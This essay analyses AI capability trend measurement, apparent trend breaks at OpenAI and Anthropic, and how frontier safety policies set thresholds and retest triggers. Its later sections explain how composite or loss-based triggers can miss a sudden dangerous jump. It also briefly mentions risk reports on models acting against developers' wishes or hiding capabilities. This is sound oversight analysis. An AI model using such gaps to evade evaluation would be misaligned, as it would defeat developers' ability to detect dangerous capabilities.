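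Stability under these checks does not make the trend safe to extrapolate. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's data. All four fit about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly.

### Conclusions that survive a change of scale

Some conclusions hold under any change of scale that keeps models in the same order. The date on which a model passed a threshold stays the same, as long as the threshold is converted to the new scale. Lags between groups also stay almost the same. If an open-weight model reaches a level that the leading model reached six months earlier, the lag is six months whether the scale is in points, minutes or doublings.

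A model's lead over a trend depends on the scale, because a trend line is straight on only some scales. In the invented table, M4's success rate on skill A is exactly on trend. Measured instead in successes per failure, the step to M4 is two and a half times the average of the earlier steps, which puts M4 one and a half models ahead of trend. Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend on cyber depends on the scale in the same way.

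Changing the scale can also remove a jump in a single series. If each new model counts as one more unit, any series of rising scores becomes a straight line, and skill D's leap at M4 disappears. Nobody would choose that scale to measure danger, since a company could speed up measured progress just by releasing models more often. But we can't rule it out from the order of the scores alone. To show that D jumped, we need to know what the scores mean, such as how much damage a model can do at each level.

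Comparisons of speed don't depend on the choice of scale when they cover the same range of capability. If one developer takes a year to go from the level of GPT-4 to the level of GPT-5 and another takes six months, the second was twice as fast over that range on every scale. Such comparisons can't show that the leading edge of AI has sped up, because the leading edge crosses each range only once.

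A sharp bend in a line is sturdier than a gradual curve. Let $y(t)$ be the score over time and $f$ a smooth change of scale. The new slope is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,f\big(y(t)\big) = f'\big(y(t)\big)\,y'(t)$$

$f'(y)$ is the same just before and just after the bend, so it cancels when one slope is divided by the other. If the speed of progress suddenly doubles on one scale, it also doubles at that moment on every smooth rescaling. But a suitable $f$ can turn a gradual acceleration into a straight line.

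This protection has two limits. Real series have only a few models a year, which is often too few to distinguish a sharp bend from a gradual curve. Joining tests can also create a sharp bend, because it does not change the scale smoothly. In the worked example, the false doubling appears as a sharp bend at year 2, where the analyst switched tests. A bend is therefore much better evidence of faster progress when it appears within a single test whose tasks separate stronger from weaker models about equally well than when it coincides with the introduction of new tasks.

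## Why measures disagree about whether progress sped up

Analysts have argued about three possible trend breaks: an industry-wide acceleration in 2024, an acceleration at Anthropic from late 2025, and a faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss from early 2026. In each case, one measure's trend bends sharply while another's bends less or stays straight. Some of these conflicts come from the measures themselves, and others reflect real differences between models.

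### Testing for a trend break

To test for a trend break, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores, then two lines that meet at some date, and checks whether the two lines fit enough better to justify the extra flexibility.

A single straight line that fits the scores well is only weak evidence against a break in the trend. Suppose eight models, released at equal intervals, score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The slope doubles after the fifth model, but a straight line still explains 97% of the variation and comes within a point of every score. If each score also had a random error of about a point, the break would be very hard to detect.

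Two lines, on the other hand, always fit at least as well as one, because the analyst can choose both the date of the bend and the new slope. A common remedy is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for every adjustable number:

$$\text{BIC} = n\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}\right) + k\,\ln n$$

Here $n$ is the number of models, $k$ is the number of adjustable numbers, and RSS is the sum of the squared errors. The fit with the lower BIC wins. A bend adds two adjustable numbers, so the fit with a bend wins only if it reduces RSS by at least 41% with eight models, or 17% with 40.

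The test is still too lenient when there are few models. If eight models' scores scatter at random around one line, two extra adjustable numbers will remove about a third of the squared error on average, so removing 41% is hardly surprising. With 40 models scattered the same way, they would typically remove only about 5%.

When Epoch AI studied the 2024 acceleration, it used the BIC to place a bend, but it judged its curves by how well they predicted later models, which is a harder test. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured the error on models from the next six months, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. Extra flexibility helps in this test only if it improves the forecasts. Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out any one model would change which curve performed best.

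An estimate from very few models can still turn out to be right. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about METR's measure, reports that METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. METR added that the pace since 2024 might be closer to one doubling every three to five months, but that figure rested on only six data points, too few to justify much confidence. Based on later models, the doubling time was about 3.5 months, within that range.

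### The 2024 acceleration

Epoch AI compared eight curves, from a constant pace to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fitted best on three measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular new rate.

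The exception was WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. WeirdML separates models less steeply than most benchmarks, but this can't explain why it shows no break in the trend. Less steep separation compresses the whole series by the same factor, so a trend whose slope doubles would still show that doubling after compression.

Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for such restricted conditions. Much of the strength of reasoning models comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, and all three measures that show acceleration focus on those subjects. If this explanation is right, the measures disagree because progress really did speed up on some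 tasks and not on others.

Another possible explanation is that WeirdML has too little history. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, and its earliest WeirdML forecast started from January 2025, after the first reasoning models had come out. The WeirdML test therefore never used a single straight line to forecast across that change, where the forecast would be most likely to fail. The ECI forecasts started earlier, from June 2024. WeirdML might have had a break that this test could not detect.

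The three measures that do show a break overlap in subject matter and include many of the same models, so they are not independent evidence. They may also share the bias that comes from designing new tests around what current models do well. However, known errors in METR's time horizons seem too small to explain a doubling or tripling of the slope. ErnestScribbler's corrections changed the doubling time by less than 10%, and the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found ends at 30 minutes, while the fast growth continued to horizons of many hours.

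Epoch AI also checked whether more frequent releases had created the acceleration. It drew lines between successive record-setting models and took a value from them for every day, so that months with many releases didn't count more than months with few. This didn't change the main conclusions.

### One industry or several companies

All of these trends combine data from different companies. In November 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist separated the data by company in a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The slope of the industry's best ECI score roughly doubled in 2024, which nostalgebraist attributes to OpenAI alone. The slope for Anthropic's models did not change this way until late 2025, when it roughly doubled.

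Two changes of this kind can look like a single break for a whole industry. In an invented example, Company X gains 10 points a year until year 2 and 20 a year after that, while Company Y gains 12 points a year until year 3 and 24 a year after that.

| Year | Company X | Company Y | Best score | Gain in best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 96 | 100 | |
| 1 | 110 | 108 | 110 | 10 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 10 |
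| 3 | 140 | 132 | 140 | 20 |
| 4 | 160 | 156 | 160 | 20 |
| 5 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 20 |
| 6 | 200 | 204 | 204 | 24 |

One company doubled its pace after year 2, but someone who followed only the best score would conclude that the industry did. Company Y's doubling doesn't affect the best score until year 6, when it looks like a modest rise from 20 to 24. Two companies each doubled their pace, but the best score never rose at four times its original rate. nostalgebraist makes the same point about OpenAI and Anthropic.

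The best score can start rising faster even when no company changes pace. Suppose one company starts at 100 and gains 10 points a year, while another starts at 80 and gains 20. The second catches up in year 2, and from then on the best score rises twice as fast. When every company improves at a constant rate, growth in the best score can speed up but never slow down, so a trend built from record-setting models is biased towards finding acceleration.

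Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, one of which used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. Its main conclusions held on that data too, so the choice of record-setters can't be the only cause of the break. This doesn't show that all three companies sped up, because the analysis fits one trend to all of them.

Whether to split the trend by company depends on what the trend is used for. A government preparing for cyberattacks should care about the best model anyone has, so for that purpose the 2024 break in the industry-wide trend was real. An analyst who wants to know why progress sped up needs each company's trend, because a cause such as better AI research assistants should affect every company that uses them.

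### How much Anthropic sped up

Anthropic's faster pace attracted more attention than OpenAI's had, because AI systems may have contributed to it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigated this with access to internal data. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

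The main public evidence that progress sped up comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It also notes that the benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

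The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports the lower figure. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Separating the companies could also add to the gap, because a baseline that includes OpenAI would already contain OpenAI's faster progress from late 2024. Both estimates describe the same Anthropic models, so this disagreement comes from the measure.

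### A jump, a steeper slope, or both

Another objection is that Anthropic produced one unusually good model rather than sped up its overall progress. Mythos Preview scored far above its predecessors, and a jump near the end of a series of scores looks a lot like a change in slope.

Suppose a company's models gain 5 points every half-year and score 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. The sixth model gains 12 points because of a one-off jump of 7, and the seventh gains the usual 5, so they score 32 and 37. An analyst who keeps the original line up to the fifth model and lets it bend there gets a new slope of 9.2 points per half-year. The pace seems to have risen to 1.84 times its earlier rate, although the underlying pace never changed. The eighth model should score 42 if there was only a one-off jump, but nearly 48 if the slope has risen.

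For Anthropic, unreleased models provide this kind of extra evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. Including the recent internal models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

The internal models don't rule out a combination of a jump and a faster trend. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well. If the faster trend starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research, the ratio becomes 1.69. The good fit is weak evidence for this combination, because adding a jump gives the curve more freedom and nearly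 always improves the fit.

The choice matters somewhat for forecasts. dprkay puts the current AECI trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. At 1.63 times the earlier pace, Anthropic would gain about 25 points in the next year instead of 29. Either figure would be a substantial acceleration, so the jump affects the estimated size of the trend break more than the evidence that one occurred.

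Anthropic's trend also depends on which of its model lines are counted. Mythos is a new line, stronger than Opus, so the company's best score combines model lines just as the industry's best score combines companies. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the recent trend was even steeper, at 34.8 points a year. The other models can't keep gaining on Mythos at that rate without overtaking it. One likely reason for their speed is that Anthropic can use Mythos to help train them, which would make the fast trend a temporary period of catching up.

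### Why Anthropic sped up

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. nostalgebraist suggests a simpler cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which benefited OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic a year later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to AI research assistants, because the assistants of 2024 were too weak. A similar doubling at Anthropic might have the same cause as OpenAI's.

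METR partly agrees with this. It thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and it quotes an Anthropic researcher who preferred an explanation that the company redacted except for the words "non-AI factor". A change in training methods could have started the faster pace, and AI assistance could now be sustaining it. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence, interprets the assessment in roughly this way in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

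Faster growth in computing power is a less likely cause. METR is confident that it does not explain the acceleration. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training, far less than outsiders had assumed.

The two remaining explanations imply different trends. If a new training method raised Anthropic's pace once, Anthropic's scores should follow a new, steeper straight line. If AI assistance is the main cause, the line should keep getting steeper as the assistants improve, unless new ideas become harder to find at the same rate. OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily, so AI assistance should eventually give OpenAI a second trend break, but nostalgebraist sees only one so far. This counts against METR's view, but not decisively, because better research takes months to show up in finished models.

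Estimates of the speed-up also differ because they describe different things. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models speed up their work about twelvefold, which seems to conflict with a mere doubling of progress. Cotra explains how both could be true. Suppose that progress is the sum of growth in training compute, $c$, and growth in the efficiency of the software, $a$. If total progress doubles while compute grows at its old rate, software progress has to rise from $a$ to $2(a+c)-c$, which is an increase by a factor of

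$$\frac{2a + c}{a} = 2 + \frac{c}{a}$$

That factor is 3 if compute and software used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if compute contributed half as much as software. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times, which allows for good ideas becoming harder to find.

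The result depends heavily on the square root. If labour mattered more than experiments, so that its exponent was 0.7 instead of 0.5, speeding up software progress 2.5-fold would take 3.7 times as much labour instead of 6.3 times. The calculation shows that a twelvefold speed-up of staff and a twofold speed-up of progress are compatible, but it doesn't show that either happened.

### OpenAI's loss

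In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of its models that doesn't use tasks at all. It is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. Give a model the words "I really like" and note the probability it assigns to the word that actually comes next, such as "chocolate". Do this for every token in a text, take the logarithms, average them, and reverse the sign:

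$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th token. A loss of 0.90 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41% for the correct token.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two lines to the results, leaving out an unreleased model. Loss fell by about .022 a year until February 2026 and by about .156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

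The ratio is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's work, gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend. According to the report, neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, shows a break at that time. METR uses the MCI in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

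Loss and task scores can easily differ, because developers measure loss before reinforcement learning begins. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI with Anthropic's own loss curve and also compared OpenAI's losses with AECI scores. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reports the comparison, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures for each model.

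| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about .904 | 127 |
| o1 | about .904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about .902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about .876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a rough minimum for a model's capabilities but no maximum, because later training can add a great deal. Loss and the index can both be right even when they disagree, because they measure models at different stages of training.

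The same comparison supports nostalgebraist's claim that OpenAI sped up before Anthropic did, though it covers only a few models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, and they scored 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic gained those 10 points in the eight months from June 2024 to February 2025, or about 15 a year. OpenAI gained its 22 points in the eleven months from GPT-4o to o3, or about 24 a year.

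### Why the index did not bend with the loss

A rise in the index while loss stays flat is easier to explain than a steep fall in loss with no visible effect on the index.

The table lets us estimate roughly how many index points the fall in loss should have added. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both non-reasoning models, and between them loss fell by .028 while the index rose by 10 points. At that rate, a fall of .022 a year would add about 8 points a year to the index, and a fall of .156 would add about 56, nearly twice Anthropic's recent pace of 29. The rate is probably too high, because GPT-4.5 benefited from other improvements too. But even a third of it would have added about 16 points a year to OpenAI's pace after February 2026, which should be visible as a trend break.

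Techkoll describes a hypothesis that METR researchers proposed on 5 December 2026, in a note that received less review than METR's full reports. They suggest that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example to reason at length or check their work, as well as in loss. Improving at this can raise benchmark scores even when loss barely changes. The balance between lowering loss and improving token use has shifted over time at OpenAI, and both the ECI and the MCI let models use output tokens flexibly.

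The explanation requires one kind of progress to slow down at about the time the other speeds up. Suppose the index rises by 20 points a year, with 3 from lower loss and 17 from better use of tokens. If lower loss starts to contribute 18, the contribution from better use of tokens has to drop to about 2, or the index will rise faster. This timing would be suspicious if the two were unrelated, but it is more plausible if OpenAI moved researchers and computing power from improving token use to lowering loss.

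OpenAI's history gives some support to that idea. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In that period OpenAI's progress came mostly from later stages of training and from reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that analysts should first try to explain the sudden fall as delayed work arriving all at once. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. One of its founders, Greg Brockman, described the model it trained around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. Once the company had solved its problems, it could apply the accumulated ideas and unused computing power in quick succession.

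The arithmetic is compatible with this account. A fall of .022 a year from late 2022 to February 2026 comes to about .07, and nine months at .156 a year adds about .12. Spread evenly over the four years, the total is less than .05 a year, so a company making steady progress at that rate could produce the same final loss if its ideas reached finished models late. The fall should slow down once the backlog is gone if gw is right, but continue if research itself has become faster.

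gw's account explains why the loss bent, but not why the index stayed straight. METR's explanation is about the second question, so the two could both be correct.

GPT-4.5 also makes the early trend look flatter than the trend in OpenAI's best models. According to Mowshowitz, it came out in 2025 with about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.2, released between them, had a higher loss. OpenAI could already reach that loss in 2025 but went back to releasing models with weaker pretraining. A trend through every model therefore reflects which models OpenAI chose to sell as well as what it could build. Part of the fall in loss in early 2026 only returned OpenAI to a level it had reached the year before.

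### Whether the loss itself is reliable

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. A small test set makes each model's loss less certain, but all the models are tested on the same code, so much of the error is shared and cancels out in comparisons between models. A greater risk is that code from a single company happens to suit the newer models, perhaps because they trained on more code of the same style. Measuring the same 13 models on several other texts would show whether this is so.

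OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it may not have corrected for this. Suppose the new tokenizer divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens. The same total loss is then averaged over fewer tokens, so a loss of .90 becomes about .95 with no change in the model. That increase would cancel about two years of progress at .022 a year. The change came too early to cause a break in 2026, but it could have flattened the earlier part of the curve. In this example, correcting for it would make the later slope about four times the earlier one, instead of about seven times.

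According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. One reason is that Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable, not the levels. The difference in shape suggests that the sevenfold figure mostly reflects OpenAI's own history rather than the pace of the whole industry.

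Evaluators could test METR's explanation by running OpenAI's models from the past four years on the same tasks twice, once with a strict limit on output tokens and once with a generous one. With the strict limit, a model can't rely on long reasoning, so its score should depend more on pretraining. If METR is right, those scores should start rising faster in early 2026, while the scores with the generous limit should show no change in trend. If neither trend changes, then probably either the fall in loss brought little new ability or the test set exaggerated the fall.

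## What threshold policies measure and what they should measure

Developers have to act on some measure of capability even while analysts disagree about which one is right. They use it to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold and when to rerun the full dangerous-capability tests. Because those tests are slow and expensive, developers use a retest trigger, a cheaper signal that it's time for another full test.

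### Four policies

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, contains narrow thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and a broad one for the overall pace of AI progress. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has published Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models. It combines the evidence in an argument rather than a formula. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes eight claims about the danger that models work against the company's wishes, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It lists as a limitation that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

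OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold, which OpenAI defines in words. For example, a model reaches "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI runs automated tests that stand in for these abilities, followed by closer studies such as expert red-teaming, and an internal safety group weighs the results.

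The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Its early-warning tests have alert thresholds below those levels, to leave time to prepare. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets each developer that signs it define its own risk tiers, but these must be measurable and refer to capabilities. The developer must also model how harm could occur and estimate its probability and severity.

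| Policy | Thresholds | How evidence is combined | What prompts a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Narrow for weapons, broad for AI research | Written risk argument | Regular reports, plus updates on individual models |
| OpenAI | Narrow, by type of harm | Judgement of an internal group | A new frontier model, or an unexpectedly large gain |
| Google DeepMind | Mostly narrow, by type of harm | Alert thresholds, then a fuller review | A new frontier model, or a material gain in performance |
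| EU code | Narrow tiers that the developer writes | Model of the harm and an estimate of risk | Points the developer sets, such as time or compute |

None of the four averages its dangerous-capability tests into one score that decides whether a model is safe, so a high mark in chemistry can't offset a low one in cybersecurity. This avoids the worst problems of weights and substitution across domains, but the problems return within each domain. A group that reads ten cyber results and decides whether they add up to "High" is still combining them, by a rule it doesn't publish. Two careful groups could look at the same zero on a cyber range and disagree about whether it outweighs a high score on single-skill tasks.

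The retest triggers, by contrast, are mostly broad. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI planned to test at every doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), Anthropic at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later moved from these numbers to judgements such as whether a gain is "material". Anthropic also set a limit of three months between tests. It reported in 2024 that it had missed one deadline by three days, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests.

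The same report admits that some tests left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as taking the best of several attempts. It also says that tests in one area had not established the policy's sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin for growth between one test and the next. Anthropic considered this a minimal risk because capabilities were improving smoothly with scale, but a buffer can't assume that improvement will be smooth.

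An older, May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar weakness. It let the company deploy a model with ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In the invented table, M3 would have seemed far enough below a threshold of .70 on skill D, but the next model crosses it.

### A threshold on the pace of progress

Unlike the other thresholds, Anthropic's threshold for AI research applies partly to a trend instead of a model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it under the policy. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress reaches twice its baseline pace, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems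 likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

An early 2026 version of the policy was ambiguous about what had to double. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in overall AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. That makes the threshold much harder to reach, because by Cotra's rough estimate, doubling the pace of progress takes about ten times as much research labour.

Anthropic said in the public version of its August Risk Report that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold,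 although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

Nobody can measure the pace of progress well enough to tell 1.97 from 2. If we treat the interval around METR's later estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, as a probability distribution, there is roughly a 40% chance that Anthropic's index was rising at more than twice its earlier rate. A yes-or-no answer leaves out this uncertainty, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

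The baseline is at least as uncertain as the current pace. The policy compares the pace with what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Anthropic's index now rises by about 29 points a year, nearly double its earlier 15. But if reinforcement learning alone would have raised the pace to 22, a doubling would mean 44 points a year, far more than the current 29. Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold therefore depends partly on why its progress sped up.

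On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on the future models it expects and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

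It makes sense to count expectations because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already months old. In its filings, for example, Anthropic warned investors on 26 October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and added on 2 November that this had already happened. An "or" in the rule also means that a forecast can bring the decision forward but can't postpone it.

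But outsiders can't check the forecast, so a company that wanted to avoid crossing a threshold could lower it. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material Anthropic had it redact.

How much this matters depends on what a developer has to do after crossing the threshold. For Anthropic, crossing it mainly brings forward plans to record critical development work, use AI to watch for threats from staff and AI systems, strengthen security, and test models' alignment more systematically. The policy also recommends more demanding steps for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to taking alone. Declaring the threshold crossed early is a fairly small burden if it leads to better monitoring, but a developer would have a strong reason to dispute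 even tiny differences in measurement if it led to a halt.

### A composite as a retest trigger

A developer that wanted to replace "material gain" with a number might use a composite score. Suppose the score gives skill D a weight of 5%, the same as if D were one of twenty equally weighted skills, and divides the other 95% equally among A, B and C. The developer reruns the full tests whenever the composite has risen by at least 0.15 since they were last run.

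| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | .38 | .48 | .58 | .70 | .80 |
| Rise since last full test | — | .10 | .20 | .12 | .22 |
| Full test? | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chance of completing all four stages | .003 | .01 | .03 | .24 | .40 |

The developer tests M1 and M3 but skips M4 because the composite has risen by only 0.12. Meanwhile, the chance of completing all four stages of the attack has risen from 3% to 24%. The developer finds out only when it tests M5, by which time the chance has reached 40%.

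Whether the rule works depends partly on luck. If the last full test had been at M2, the rise by M4 would have been .22 and the rule would have worked. The timing of the developer's last test makes no difference to an attacker, so a good trigger shouldn't depend on it.

Lowering the threshold to .10 helps less than it seems to, because the composite rises by .0975 in an ordinary step and by .1225 at M4. If the composite is based on 1,000 independent questions, sampling error would trigger full tests after about 45% of ordinary steps, and the developer would still miss the jump about 15% of the time. Keeping the threshold at .15 and raising D's weight to at least 11% would work, but someone has to know in advance that D is the skill to worry about.

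In the one real test so far, a composite trigger would probably have prompted new cyber tests, because Claude Mythos Preview was months ahead of trend on both the general index and cyber tasks. The invented case depends on a narrow jump without a broad one. A specialised model or extra training on one subject could produce that, but nobody knows how often it will happen.

Other easily measured signals fail in different ways. Pretraining loss hardly changed between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, so a rule to retest after a fall of 0.02 would not have triggered, although the general index rose by 22 points. A trigger based on pretraining compute would have the same weakness, because much of that gain came from later training. A time limit is cruder but doesn't depend on any score. If the five invented models come out six months apart, a six-month limit would require a full test of every model, including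 M4. It works less well when a company releases several models between tests.

Anthropic used another kind of broad trigger in February 2026. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Instead of relying on that judgement alone, it followed an earlier promise to write a report on sabotage risk for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This trigger only requires judging which model is better, without measuring by how much. It also errs towards too many reports, which is the right direction when an unnecessary report does little harm compared with a missed danger.

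### Narrow triggers and false alarms

The obvious remedy for a diluted composite is to watch each skill separately. With twenty skills, though, some scores will rise by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm for a new model is

$$1 - (1 - .05)^{20} \approx .64$$

A developer that releases four models a year would have about a 98% chance of at least one false alarm a year. After a few false alarms, staff might start explaining away real ones too.

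The simplest correction is a stricter cutoff. If each test has only a .25% chance of a false alarm, the chance across all twenty falls to about 5%. But it also misses more small gains. If each test has 100 tasks and a skill really improves from .15 to .25, the lenient cutoff detects the improvement about 62% of the time, and the strict one about 23%.

Repeating the tests that raise an alarm works better. If the developer runs a fresh comparison of the old and new models on those skills, and acts only if the second result also passes the 5% cutoff, the overall false-alarm rate is again about 5%, but the chance of catching the gain from .15 to .25 is .62 squared, or about 38%, instead of 23%. This requires little extra testing, because on average only one skill in twenty needs a second run if nothing has changed.

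The trade-off between false alarms and missed gains doesn't matter much for a jump like the one in skill D, because a rise of .55 is about eleven times the standard error and would pass any of these cutoffs. The trade-off is a problem for detecting gradual progress, but developers have several later chances to notice that. So a developer that mainly fears sudden jumps can use strict cutoffs, as long as D is on the list.

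### OpenAI's proposal to cap loss

OpenAI's chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so developers should track pretraining loss, or perplexity, and use it to inform shared safety standards. One of the better arguments for this measure is that a list of narrow tests can't include abilities that nobody has thought of.

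*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about .68 to .70. He doesn't know what they will be, and warns that "we may not be testing for them today". He also expects today's methods of auditing models to keep getting less reliable. He therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would not cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. An example of such a milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

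A threshold of this kind is a level, so it needs only a scale that ranks models correctly. This is an advantage over any rule about the pace of progress.

Choosing the level is much harder. Nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. The proposed window is also narrow compared with recent progress. At OpenAI's pace before February 2026, its loss would have taken about eleven months to fall from .70 to .68. At the pace since then, it would take about seven weeks, so a single new model could easily take the loss from above the window to below it.

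Companies also measure loss differently. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that Kaplan accepts loss as an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that each company tests on its own code. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If one company's tokenizer produces 30% more tokens for the same text, a loss of .90 becomes .69, and the model would appear to be inside Pachocki's window without predicting the text any better.

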